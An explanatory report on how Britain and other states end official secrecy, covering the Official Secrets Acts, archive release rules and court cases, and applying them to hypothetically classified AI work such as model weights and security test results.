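# How Britain, France and China end official secrecy, and whether classified AI work could be reopened

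## What it means to reverse official secrecy

Official secrecy is the set of rules a state uses to keep some information from the public and punish people who disclose it. It begins with classification, an official decision to protect information at a stated level because its disclosure would harm the state. Countries end secrecy in quite different ways, and the differences would matter if a government classified work on artificial intelligence and later wanted to reverse that decision.

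Britain classifies records under administrative policy, punishes disclosure under its Official Secrets Acts, and expects departments to transfer historical records to an archive by the time the records are 20 years old. France protects defence secrets through its penal and defence codes, while a separate heritage code sets how long archives stay closed. China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, requires officials to set a term for each secret when they classify it. In the United States, by comparison, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010) automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value at the end of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, unless an exemption applies.

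### One file, three events

Suppose a British ministry tests an AI model in 2026 to find out whether it can break into the control systems of power stations. The test shows that it can, and an official marks the report SECRET. An official may later remove the marking, which is declassification. The ministry may send the report to The National Archives, the state archive in London. The public may get to read it, usually through that archive, which is release. These are separate events, and removing the marking does not by itself make the report public.

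Britain has three classification levels, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Under the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024), only the information's creator, in the organisation that produced it, can change the level. Suppose the creator lowers the report to OFFICIAL in 2031, once the power companies have repaired their systems. This is about as close to declassification as the British scheme comes, because OFFICIAL covers most of what government produces. But the report stays in the ministry's own store, and anyone who wants it has to ask under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Act gives the public a right to request official information but lists exemptions, so the ministry may still refuse, for instance because some pages contain personal details about living engineers.

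In 2046 the report turns 20 and goes to the archive, but that doesn't open it to the public either. *Principles for determining the access status of records on transfer* (The National Archives, 2016) explains that a department can transfer a record open or closed. A closed record stays unavailable for its closure period, the number of years for which the law keeps it from the public. If nobody had lowered the report's level in 2031, it would probably not have been transferred at all, because under The National Archives' *Sensitivity review* guidance, departments retain records above OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, the more guarded part of the lowest level. The Cabinet Office tells officials not to deface original historical records with new markings, so a file that is open to the public may well still have SECRET stamped on its cover.

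The public can also read the report without going through an archive. A journalist might request it in 2028, and the ministry can't refuse just because it is marked SECRET. Under the Cabinet Office's policy, a classification may help officials judge whether an exemption applies, but it doesn't justify one by itself. If the request succeeds, the creator clears a copy for the public and the original stays where it was. Someone could also leak the report to a newspaper. Thousands of people might then read it, but it would remain SECRET because the newspaper is not its creator and can't declassify it.

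Declassifying a document does not always make it available to the public. When an earlier version of the 25-year rule took effect, the press covered it excitedly, but American researchers who contacted the US archives learned that they could not read any of the documents, according to In These Times' *Declassified, But Still Unavailable*. Archivists first have to process such records for release, as the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents, notes in its guide to requesting records. *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (David, 2007) also found that, across the wider American programme, agencies had declassified a fairly large share of the records they reviewed, but major problems still hampered public access to them.

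### Secrecy law and archive law

Two bodies of law apply to these events. Secrecy law makes it a crime for people to disclose certain information, wherever the document is kept. In Britain, most offences under the Official Secrets Act 1989 require the disclosure to be damaging and to concern a subject such as defence or intelligence. Archive law governs the records themselves. Britain's Public Records Act 1958 and Freedom of Information Act determine when a department must hand over a file and on what grounds the file may stay closed.

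Strictly speaking, the British marking belongs to neither, because the Cabinet Office's scheme has no statute of its own. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees nuclear safety and security in Britain, warns readers not to confuse its classification policy with disclosure policy. Information that needs no classification may still be commercially sensitive, and a senior executive has to approve its release.

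Because the two bodies of law act on different things, a state can relax one and leave the other alone. Parliament could halve the 20-year deadline for handing over records without amending the 1989 Act. Files would come out sooner, but the people who wrote them could still face prosecution for describing the damaging parts that officials had redacted. Parliament could also repeal an offence while keeping every file closed. A retired scientist could then talk freely about the work, but nobody could check the account against the records. A government will probably find the first reform more comfortable, because officials can redact a file before releasing it but can't redact what a retired scientist says.

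Governments can also restrict access to records without changing how they are classified. In the United States, the Pentagon has proposed a law that would let the defence secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information" from public requests (CBS News, *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*). Because these records are not classified, no declassification rule would open them.

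### The AI work at issue

Four kinds of AI work are plausible candidates for classification. The most obvious is model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the code to run them, they make up a working AI model. RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training methods are a second candidate, and they are harder to contain. A lab can keep weights on a few secured servers, but RAND points out in a separate report that insights about training are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

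The third kind is security test results. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two leading American AI companies, announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government, and they are not publishing their methods. The fourth kind is military use, meaning which systems the armed forces and intelligence agencies run and what they use them for. This category is growing. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered national security agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster.

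The cryptography findings also show that research can become secret before it is formally classified. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and that the companies did so (published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The agency is now considering security clearances for people who do such sensitive work, and a first look at any significant finding. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

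One argument for classifying such work is that it could be stolen. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls for protecting model weights against theft and sabotage to a standard that matches the national security risk, which most frontier companies don't yet meet. According to RAND, stolen training insights could save a rival state years of work. Secrecy also gives defenders time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, and until others have done the same, a published attack would help criminals. But rivals can make the same discoveries. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, and he expects foreign companies to continue any research that Americans are barred from doing. Secrecy can also lead to worse decisions. *Domestic frontier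 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which is otherwise open to a tightly guarded state-backed AI project, warns that secrecy can leave facts and policy options without debate or sense-checking. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that a small group increasingly decides who may use frontier models, on terms that outsiders can't see.

How long secrecy lasts depends largely on whether a rival can rediscover the secret. Anyone with a strong enough model can look for a flaw in a public encryption algorithm, and one of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. But a rival that wants a particular set of model weights must steal it or train its own, so secrecy should last longer for weights than for mathematics. It is also possible to want a result kept secret without wanting the research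 to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI take roughly that position. They withhold their methods but endorse the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### Four tests of reversibility

If the reason for a secret can lapse within a year or two, it matters whether the secrecy can end too. Reversibility is the extent to which the openness that existed before classification can be restored, in law and in practice. Four tests help measure it.

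*Does secrecy end without a new decision?* Under automatic expiry, secret status lapses on a set date even if officials do nothing. Without it, information stays secret until someone acts, and doing nothing is usually easier. Britain has a limited version. The creator of information that is sensitive only for a fixed time can mark it EMBARGOED, with a date and instructions for what happens then. But this is optional and isn't available for TOP SECRET information. Exemptions matter as much as the date. Even in the United States, which has automatic declassification, some information can stay classified for 75 years, including key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, according to the US National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*. Officials who came to see model weights as a weapon would presumably want a similar exemption for them.

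*Can anyone outside the classifying body compel release?* In Britain a user of classified information may challenge its level with a reasoned argument, but the creator decides. Members of the public can request a closed record from The National Archives at any time, and the archive must then review it in consultation with the department responsible. A right to a review is weaker than a right to the record, as a recent American dispute over AI suggests. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had finished a framework for evaluating AI models and would not disclose the contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed a freedom of information request and sued. The government promptly handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been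 partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

*Is what comes out still complete and useful?* British departments redact whatever remains sensitive before they transfer a file, and they must destroy records at 20 years if nobody has selected them for preservation and no business need remains. Technical material also goes out of date. RAND cites evidence that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that pace held, by the time a training method was released after four years, others could get the same result with 1/64 of the computing power. The method would still be useful to historians and accident investigators, but mostly not to engineers. Model weights released without the code to run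 them would be of little use to anybody.

Britain has an established procedure for re-closure, the withdrawal of records that had been open. Under The National Archives' *Reclosure Policy*, a government department, a member of the public or the archive's own staff can ask for a record to be re-closed. The archive may suspend access while a panel decides, and the panel considers earlier public access but isn't bound by it. The policy's examples are mostly personal information, such as home addresses and post-mortem reports, but it also allows for departments that find sensitive information when they re-review their old files. Readers keep the right to request a re-closed record. Re-closure works well enough on a single paper file, but hardly at all on model weights that people have already downloaded.

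Opening a file does not by itself free the people who worked on it to discuss it. The Cabinet Office holds that everyone who works with government has a duty of confidentiality, whether or not the information is marked. Researchers can also lose access to their own work. One of Reuters' sources said that the US government might classify some non-American cryptographers' work so that they could no longer read it themselves. If a government reversed such a decision after five years, the researchers would get their papers back, but they would have been unable to build on them in the meantime.

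## Whom Britain's Official Secrets Acts bind, and for how long

People who have worked on a British official secret still have a legal duty to keep it after the work ends, and that duty depends little on how the file is marked. It comes mainly from the Official Secrets Act 1989, which punishes leaks, and the National Security Act 2023, which punishes people who obtain or disclose information for a foreign power. Neither Act sets a date on which a secret ends. How long someone must stay silent depends mostly on the job they held and the harm the information could still do.

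### From the 1911 Act to the 2023 Act

For most of the twentieth century, section 1 of the Official Secrets Act 1911 covered spying and section 2 covered leaks of almost any official information. Parliament replaced section 2 with the Official Secrets Act 1989, which took effect in March 1990 and protects "more limited classes of official information".

The spying offences lasted another three decades, along with amending Acts of 1920 and 1939, and their wording became outdated. The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, noted in *Protection of official data* (2020) that the old Acts still referred to a "sketch" and a "secret official pass word". They also made it a crime to collect information useful to "an enemy", but it was unclear whether a court would count a terrorist group as one.

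The National Security Act 2023 repealed the Official Secrets Acts of 1911, 1920 and 1939, according to the Home Office's *National Security Act factsheet* (2023), and the new spying offences came into force on 20 December 2023. Magistrates can still issue search warrants under the 1911 Act where the police suspect an offence was committed before that date. Otherwise, the 1989 Act is the only Official Secrets Act still in force.

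### What the markings do

British government documents get their classification levels from Cabinet Office policy and their release dates from archive law, not from the *Official Secrets Act 1989*. None of the Act's sixteen sections mentions the levels or contains a release date. The Cabinet Office policy keeps SECRET for very sensitive information that needs stronger protection and TOP SECRET for the most sensitive national security material.

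An official can therefore break the law by leaking an unmarked note about a submarine's location. Leaking a paper marked SECRET is not an offence under the Act if the Act doesn't cover its subject or if disclosure would do no harm. The marking still matters as evidence, because an official would struggle to persuade a jury that there was no reason to expect damage from leaking a document with TOP SECRET on every page.

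The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to people because of the work they do. Although people talk about "signing the Official Secrets Act", nothing in it requires a signature. A signed promise can, however, create a separate duty under contract law, as it did for the spy George Blake.

### The 1989 Act, step by step

In the earlier example, the ministry tested an AI model that can break into power stations' control systems. A civil servant who ran the test now wants to tell a newspaper about it.

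The information first has to concern a subject that the *Official Secrets Act 1989* protects. Section 1 covers security and intelligence, meaning the work of the intelligence services and people who support them. Section 2 covers defence, including weapons research and plans for keeping essential services running in wartime. Section 3 covers international relations and anything that another state or an international organisation supplied in confidence. Section 4 covers information whose disclosure would lead to crimes, help prisoners escape or hamper the police, along with what the authorities learn from phone tapping and certain other surveillance under warrant. A paper on hospital waiting times would normally fall outside all four sections, even if it embarrassed the government. The power station test probably falls under section 4, because publishing the details would be likely to lead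 to a crime. Section 2 might also apply if the ministry ran the test as part of its planning for war.

Only certain people, including Crown servants and government contractors, can commit the offences in sections 1 to 4. Crown servants include ministers, civil servants, diplomats, the police and members of the armed forces. Government contractors are people outside government who provide it with goods or services, or who are employed to help provide them, and could include staff at an AI company. The offences cover former Crown servants and contractors as well as current ones. A minister can also notify someone in writing that the strictest rule in section 1 applies to them, if their work is connected with the intelligence services and national security requires it. Each notice lasts five years, and the minister can renew it but must revoke it once the work ends. After a notice lapses, the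 person still can't disclose the intelligence information they acquired while it was in force.

For most officials and contractors, the disclosure also has to be damaging. A defence disclosure is damaging if it weakens the armed forces' ability to do their job, leads to the deaths of service members, seriously damages military equipment or endangers British interests or citizens abroad. Prosecutors only have to show that one of these effects was likely, not that it happened. The test is easier to meet for intelligence. A document qualifies if it belongs to a class whose disclosure would be likely to harm the intelligence services' work, even if the document itself is fairly harmless. When the information came from a foreign government, the fact that it is confidential may be enough. Section 4 applies a similar test of likely effects to information about crime, but not to material from phone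 tapping. In all these cases, the accused has a defence if they didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to believe, that the information was protected or, where the offence requires damage, that disclosing it would be damaging.

The Act contains no dates, but the damage test makes time important. Once the power companies had repaired their systems in 2031, describing the old weakness would no longer be likely to lead to a crime, so a prosecution under section 4 would probably fail, even if the document were still marked SECRET. For ordinary officials, the criminal duty tends to weaken as the information becomes harmless. This form of expiry is imprecise and uncomfortable to rely on, because the civil servant has to guess in advance what a jury would think.

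Lastly, the disclosure must lack lawful authority. A Crown servant has authority only when making a disclosure in accordance with their official duty. A contractor needs official authorisation, or must be sharing the information for the purposes of the contract without breaking an official restriction. The civil servant could therefore brief the officials responsible for power stations, but would need permission to brief a reporter, even if the report had been lowered to OFFICIAL.

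The maximum penalty for a leak is two years in prison, a fine or both. Someone who fails to look after a document, or keeps it when they should have returned it, faces up to three months. Prosecutors in England and Wales need the consent of the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, or, when the information concerns crime, of the Director of Public Prosecutions. The House of Commons Library's *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy* puts the number of prosecutions at fewer than one a year. Some of those collapse. In 2008 prosecutors dropped charges against Derek Pasquill, a Foreign Office civil servant, shortly before his trial, according to a media law text from Oxford University Press. The Act probably works more through fear of prosecution and dismissal than through prosecution itself.

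### Stricter rules for spies, looser ones for journalists

Under section 1(1) of the *Official Secrets Act 1989*, current and former members of the intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose any information about security or intelligence that they got through their work, whether or not the disclosure is damaging. The same rule applies to anyone a minister has notified that they are bound by it. It also covers statements that purport to reveal such information, so a retired officer who invents a story about an operation and presents it as fact can commit the offence.

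If an intelligence service had run the power station test, its staff would therefore still have to stay silent in 2031 about a weakness that no longer existed. A civil servant in another ministry who disclosed the same facts would commit an offence only if the disclosure was damaging.

Section 5 covers journalists and other members of the public who receive a leak and pass it on. For information about intelligence, defence or international relations, prosecutors have to show that the further disclosure was damaging and that the person knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that it would be. Section 6 covers secrets that Britain shared with another state and that leaked from there. It explicitly exempts information that the other state has already officially made public. Sections 1 to 5 contain no such exception, which helps explain how a British official can still commit a crime by repeating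 something the public already knows.

A contractor or notified person who isn't British commits no offence by disclosing the information abroad, unless they are also a Crown servant or disclose it in a British territory that the Act covers. In 2020, the Law Commission recommended closing this gap.

### Protected information and trade secrets

The *National Security Act 2023* is aimed at people who work for, or want to help, a foreign power, and its penalties are far heavier. Section 1 makes it an offence for them to obtain, copy, record, keep or disclose "protected information" if they know, or ought reasonably to know, that their purpose is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The maximum sentence for this offence is life imprisonment.

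Protected information is a much broader category than classified information. It includes anything to which access is restricted in any way to protect the country's safety or interests, and anything for which a person would reasonably expect such a restriction. The government's *National Security Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* give the examples of unclassified information behind a password or inside a government building with controlled entry. A file that a contractor carelessly leaves unsecured is still protected if it ought to have been secure.

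Declassification alone would therefore change little under this offence, which depends on whether access to the information is restricted rather than on a person's former job. If the ministry lowered its power station report to OFFICIAL but kept it on a restricted server for security reasons, the report would still be protected information. If The National Archives then opened it to every reader, it would presumably stop being protected, because nobody would be restricting access.

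Section 2 creates a separate offence for trade secrets, which covers information the government hasn't classified or even seen. The information must meet three conditions: experts in the field don't generally know it or have access to it; it has actual or potential commercial value that would suffer if they did; and people could reasonably be expected to take steps to keep it secret. Someone who obtains or discloses such information without permission, for a foreign power or intending to benefit one, faces up to 14 years in prison. The *Explanatory Notes* give the example of an employee who passes a secret about sensitive AI technology, known to only a few colleagues, to someone working for a foreign state. Both commit an offence, and prosecutors wouldn't have to show any harm to national security.

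A trade secret can also end without any official decision. If a rival laboratory independently published the same training method and the field learned of it, the method would no longer fit the definition. Someone who disclosed it afterwards would not commit this offence, though they might still breach their employment contract.

Ministers considered loosening the foreign power requirement to cover conduct merely capable of benefiting a foreign power, which describes much ordinary defence reporting. The Home Office's *Legislation to counter state threats (hostile state activity) consultation* (2022) explains that they rejected this because it could criminalise legitimate journalism. But the two Acts overlap. Under section 5(6) of the 1989 Act, anyone who discloses information that they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, came from certain spying offences can face up to two years in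 prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove damage.

### Spycatcher and Blake

Two former intelligence officers' memoirs tested what happens to the duty once a secret is out. Peter Wright, who had worked for MI5, the domestic security service, published *Spycatcher* abroad in 1987 while the British government was trying to keep its contents out of newspapers at home. In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to keep restraining the newspapers because anyone who wanted the book could by then get it. But in the judges' view, Wright himself owed the Crown a lifelong duty of confidence.

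George Blake worked for the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and spied for the Soviet Union from 1951. A court sentenced him to 42 years in prison in 1961, but he escaped five years later and reached Moscow. In 1990 the London publisher Jonathan Cape published his autobiography. Cape had agreed to pay him £150,000 in advances and still owed him about £90,000 when the Attorney General sued to stop him collecting it.

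By then the book's contents were no longer confidential, and disclosing them did the public no damage. In *Attorney General v. Blake and Another* (2000), the House of Lords nevertheless awarded the government a sum equal to whatever the publisher still owed Blake, because he had broken a contract. In 1944 he had signed a promise, with no end date, not to divulge in the press or in a book any official information he gained through his job. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading judgment, wrote that an "absolute rule against disclosure, visible to all, makes good sense" for intelligence officers, because colleagues and informers need to trust one another. He also noted that publishing the book was a crime under the secrecy laws even though the information was no longer secret.

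Nicholls's argument about trust is serious. An informer deciding whether to talk to MI6 in 2026 may well care whether its officers will write about informers in 2056, and a rule that depended on each officer's judgment of what was still harmful would be less reassuring. But the argument applies less to technical knowledge, which usually doesn't come from an informer. An engineer who describes an obsolete method of testing AI models doesn't betray anyone's trust in the same way, but if the engineer worked for an intelligence service, section 1(1) treats that disclosure the same as one about an informer.

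The contract ruling probably has limited reach. Nicholls called the case exceptional and said that making someone hand over profits requires more than a simple breach of contract. He relied on the special position of the intelligence services and on Blake's notoriety, without which the book would not have earned such large payments. He found support in a similar American case, in which the Supreme Court took a former CIA employee, Frank Snepp's, profits from a book that contained no classified information. Both men had worked for intelligence services, so extending the ruling to a civilian researcher who once signed a confidentiality agreement for a government AI project would be a considerable step.

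### Shayler and the missing defence

Blake's lawyers had also argued that section 1(1), by punishing disclosures that did no damage, was incompatible with Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The judges left the question open because the contract claim was enough to decide the case, but they had to answer a closely related one two years later.

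David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, gave information to the Mail on Sunday in 1997, including allegations that the security services had acted illegally. Prosecutors charged him under sections 1 and 4 of the 1989 Act, and he wanted to argue that his disclosures were in the public interest. The judge ruled before the trial that the Act allowed no such defence, and the Court of Appeal agreed. Five judges in the House of Lords unanimously upheld that conclusion in *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002) and found the two sections compatible with Article 10. The Central Criminal Court convicted him that November, according to the LCCSA, an association of criminal defence solicitors in London.

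The judges reasoned that the ban is not absolute, even for a former officer who wants to disclose wrongdoing, because the officer can ask for authorisation to speak and can go to court if the service refuses. If the court upholds the refusal, the officer has to accept it. This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to publish a memoir and can wait, but a much weaker one for someone who believes that a dangerous system is about to go into use, since the organisation they want to expose makes the first decision.

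The UK Human Rights Blog's *Official secrets and the powerful disinfectant* (2011) points out that the judges in Shayler's case didn't consider section 5, so a journalist might still be able to argue that human rights law requires some form of public interest defence under that section.

### The reform that stalled

The Cabinet Office asked the Law Commission to review these laws in 2015. In 2017 the Commission took the provisional view that the difficulties of a public interest defence outweighed its benefits, and critics objected. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Any reform to the law on official secrets must provide robust protection* (2017) called for the defence to be available to everyone engaged in public interest journalism, including sources. After receiving more than 1,200 responses, the Commission changed its mind. Its final report of September 2020 concluded that some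 prosecutions possible under the 1989 Act would not clearly be compatible with Article 10.

The Law Commission recommended a defence for anyone charged under the 1989 Act, though not for people charged with spying. The accused would have to prove that both what they disclosed and how they disclosed it were in the public interest. Someone who released a memo exposing an unlawful programme might succeed, but might lose the defence if they released thousands of unrelated files with it. For public servants the defence would be a last resort. They would normally take their concerns to a new independent commissioner, who would investigate, with the power to compel cooperation, and decide how much of the findings to disclose. The Commission doubted that existing routes, such as the police and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, would always work, especially when the matter was urgent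 and it wasn't clear who would investigate.

Other proposals were stricter on officials. The Commission thought Parliament should consider longer sentences for some offences, because a single leak can now contain terabytes of data. It also proposed that, when the accused is a Crown servant or contractor, prosecutors should have to prove a guilty state of mind instead of damage, for example that the person knew or believed that the disclosure would cause damage. The Commission reasoned that proving damage in open court may require the government to reveal more secrets than the original leak did, so the worst leaks can be the hardest to prosecute. Prosecutors would still have had to prove damage in cases against journalists and other civilians.

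That problem is real, but the proposed solution would have had a serious drawback. Depending on how Parliament worded the new offence, a court could have convicted an official for believing a disclosure would do harm, even if it did none and was never likely to. The damage test is also the part of the Act that lets ordinary officials speak more freely as a secret gets old. Many people who responded to the government's 2021 consultation wanted to keep the test, and many supported the public interest defence as protection against ministers who might use the Act to hide wrongdoing or embarrassing mistakes.

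The strongest argument against the defence is probably that a court can consider it only after the disclosure. If the jury decides that the leaker misjudged the public interest, punishing the leaker won't make the information secret again. A junior official may also see one alarming document without knowing what else depends on keeping it secret. The Commission responded by making the commissioner the first resort and the defence the second. This seems sensible, since most people with a genuine concern would have somewhere safe to take it before they considered calling a newspaper.

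The government firmly rejected the defence, the legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg reported. He called this bad news for officials who accidentally leave defence briefings in public and even worse for broadcasters who report what is in them. In July 2022 the Home Office announced that it would not legislate on the 1989 Act "at this time". Officials therefore kept the damage test, which the Commission had wanted to remove but the Home Office accepted was an important safeguard. They did not get the new protections the Commission had proposed, though the Home Office promised better guidance on how staff could raise concerns internally.

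In the 2023 Act, Parliament acted on the report's proposals on spying but left most of the law on leaks unchanged. In April 2026, the *Official Secrets Act 1989* still had its damage test and two-year maximum sentence, and it had no public interest defence or independent commissioner. An intelligence officer who thinks a service is wrongly concealing the results of an AI test still has to ask that service for permission to publish them.

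## When British government records are released

People who leave secret government work remain bound to secrecy, sometimes for life. Departments must send the files they choose to preserve to The National Archives within 20 years, and the public can usually read them soon after that deadline. But a department has several lawful ways to keep a record secret for longer.

### From 50 years to 20

Until the late 1950s, departments had no formal duty to hand over their papers. The Public Records Act 1958 gave them 30 years to transfer the records they selected, but the public had a right to read them only after 50, according to The National Archives' *History of the Public Records Acts*. A second Act in 1967 cut the 50-year wait to 30. This opened the records of the First World War, and at the start of 1972 the government also opened most of those from the Second World War.

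The National Archives' *20 year rule FAQs* (2012) points out that what people called the 30-year rule was really two rules, one for transferring records and one for access to them. Access now depends on the Freedom of Information Act, which since January 2005 has let people ask for a record of any age. A record's age still affects access because some of the Act's exemptions expire after a certain time.

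In October 2007 the Prime Minister, Gordon Brown, asked Paul Dacre, the editor of the Daily Mail, to review the 30-year rule with the historian David Cannadine and a former senior official, Joseph Pilling. Their report of January 2009 called the rule "anachronistic and unsustainable", as noted in *Proposal to Halve Thirty Year Rule*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon. They proposed a 15-year limit for all documents, including existing ones, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Big reduction in '30 year rule' recommended by independent review team* (2009). Dacre thought the perception of secrecy was breeding "public cynicism", Press Gazette's *Paul Dacre* reported.

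The government settled on 20 years. Its reasons, given in the UK government's *Government Response to the 30-Year Rule Review* (2010), were mostly about how officials behave. Ministers and civil servants need to discuss options frankly, and they might stop writing things down if they expected early publication. Many civil servants are still in government after 15 years, and releasing old papers could draw them back into old disputes. Reviewers also judge a file's historical importance better after more time has passed. The career argument supports a 20-year rule less well than the government wanted, since plenty of officials serve for longer than that. Cost probably mattered just as much. Departments already held at least two million paper files between 20 and 30 years old, and the government gave them no extra money to review them.

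These reasons have little to do with how long a technical secret takes to become harmless. The government also declined to set different deadlines for different subjects. Dacre's team had heard no evidence that this would work, and ministers thought that picking out priority files would be expensive and would delay everything else. A file about a technology that changes every few months therefore has the same 20-year deadline as a file on any other subject.

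### Ten years to catch up

Parliament made the change in the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. Starting in 2013, departments had ten years to catch up by transferring two years' worth of records each year. A ministerial statement on the website Parallel Parliament (2012) estimated that this would affect 3.3 million records and cost between £34.7 million and £38.5 million.

A year into the transition, Sir Alex Allan reviewed progress for the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant. Most departments told him they were on track, but Allan found the Foreign Office far behind (*Records Review*, 2014). The department could prepare only about 140,000 ordinary files during the transition, around 40% of those it eventually expected to transfer, so it proposed to start with the files historians were most likely to want.

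The department, now the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, is still behind. In August 2025 the FCDO (2025) gave itself until 2029 to review its high-priority files from 1996 to 2002. The files it is preparing for transfer in 2026 date from 1995 and 1996, and include its papers on non-proliferation and defence. Under the 20-year rule it should have reached 2006, so Britain still has something close to a 30-year rule for these records. The FCDO won't start reviewing lower-priority files from 1983 to 2002 until it has finished the high-priority ones, and by then some will be more than 45 years old.

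Things may not improve soon. In May 2025 the department told the Advisory Council on National Records and Archives, the independent body that examines requests to withhold old records, that it might fail to meet its legal duties on record keeping. The Council's chair wrote to the department's top official, but the Council was still worried after the reply, according to The National Archives' *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). The Ministry of Defence has done better, and had finished reviewing its records from 2003 by the time of its 2024 return (MOD, 2024).

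### One file, from selection to the archive

Before 2046 the ministry in the earlier example has to decide whether its report on the AI model and the power stations is worth keeping. Its officials make that choice under the guidance of the Keeper of Public Records, who is also the chief executive of The National Archives. Allan found that departments generally select between 2% and 5% of their records for preservation, though the defence and foreign ministries and the Cabinet Office often keep far more. Departments destroy the rest once they have no further use for it.

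Records can most easily be lost unnoticed at selection, because nobody has to argue that they are sensitive and the Advisory Council doesn't review the decision. In 2009 the Ministry of Defence destroyed a file on British military advice to India about the Golden Temple in Amritsar, which Indian troops stormed in 1984. The ministry had two manuals on highly classified papers. One required staff to pass them to the records team for review. Staff followed the other, which was out of date and allowed them to destroy the papers with two signatures.

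If the ministry selects the AI report, a sensitivity reviewer reads it page by page. Reviewers are often former department staff working part time. The Foreign Office had about 40 of them in 2014, and some departments had only one. They look for material that a freedom of information exemption still covers, and they consult any other department whose secrets might be in the file. The National Archives wants them to black out a few words if they can, remove whole pages if they can't, and close the entire file only as a last resort.

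Allan's review came about because of a mistake at this stage. In January 2014 the press picked up two documents in a file the Cabinet Office had released, which showed that the Special Air Service (SAS) had advised India about the temple. The reviewer had missed the references. Allan thought it arguable that the government didn't need to hide this after 30 years, and that publishing the full story at once would have made the early coverage less sensational. He also noticed that junior officials often decide what to withhold, and that the personal risks they face favour caution. That seems right, since a reviewer who withholds a harmless page is very unlikely to prompt an inquiry ordered by the Prime Minister.

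After the review, the ministry can open the AI report without asking anyone outside government. If it wants to transfer the report but keep it closed, it has to give its reasons to the Advisory Council, which can challenge them but doesn't make the final decision. If it wants to keep the report itself, it needs approval from the Secretary of State for Culture, Media and Sport, who decides after hearing the Council's advice.

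Even an open file may take a while to reach readers because the archive has to prepare it. Digital files can be available much sooner. The National Archives published the records of the Dawn Sturgess Inquiry, which examined a fatal nerve agent poisoning, on the day they arrived.

### Keeping a record past 20 years

Under section 3(4) of the *Public Records Act 1958*, a department may retain a record, meaning keep it past the deadline, if it is "required for administrative purposes" or ought to be kept "for any other special reason".

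Administrative purposes cover records still in use, such as a live contract, and backlogs a department hasn't yet processed. Approval on these grounds normally lasts one to five years, according to The National Archives' *Retention* (2016). The special reason is usually security. It applies when a record is still too highly classified for the archive to hold and nobody can estimate when it will be safe to release. Those approvals last up to ten years, after which the department must review the record and ask for more time if it still wants to keep it.

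This resembles automatic expiry but is weaker. The department's permission to keep the record expires after ten years, but its contents do not automatically stop being secret. The department can reapply any number of times, though it has to give a current reason. The archive tells departments to judge a record by how sensitive it is at the time of the review, so a SECRET stamp from 2026 would not be enough to keep the AI report back in 2046.

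Intelligence records avoid most of this procedure. Departments keep them under a standing approval, DCMS's *The Security and Intelligence Instrument* (2021), which took effect in January 2022 and runs until the end of 2031. It is the fourth such approval, according to Civil Service World's *Government renews powers for long-term withholding of public records*. The stated reason is that transferring the records would "create a risk of prejudice to national security". The approval covers the records of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ (the agency that intercepts communications), and related papers in other departments, including the Treasury and the Department for Transport. It also covers the agencies' methods and capabilities, and information that anyone has given the government in confidence to protect national security. If GCHQ had helped run the power station test, or the AI company had confidentially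 explained how its model worked, the ministry could probably keep those parts of the report without a separate application.

Departments don't have to use the approval. The National Archives tells them to review intelligence papers in the normal way and release whatever is no longer sensitive, and GCHQ and MI5 have both transferred some old records. Outsiders have little chance of checking how often departments release such papers. The Advisory Council doesn't advise on retentions under the approval. When someone asked the archive how many Cabinet Office and prime ministerial records had stopped being retained under it since 2022, the archive replied in *Drafting and adoption of the Security and Intelligence Instrument* that it didn't hold the figure, because departments need not declare which records they keep this way.

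Other standing approvals cover whole categories of records, including those on the defence uses of atomic energy. These approvals can end, and by 2019 several earlier ones on defence matters had expired without ministers renewing them.

### Exemptions that expire and exemptions that don't

In 2010 the UK government planned for some freedom of information exemptions to expire as records age, and Parliament changed the law that year. The exemptions for policy-making, legal advice, audits, court records and official investigations end after 20 years. Those for commercial interests and for relations between the governments within the United Kingdom last 30 years, partly because some big contracts run for more than 20. The exemptions for national security, defence and international relations have no fixed end.

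Personal information can stay closed longer than any contract. When reviewers don't know whether someone is alive, they assume that the person will live to 100 and that an adult was 16 when the record was made. Allan found that personal data accounted for 70% of closures in records at the archive.

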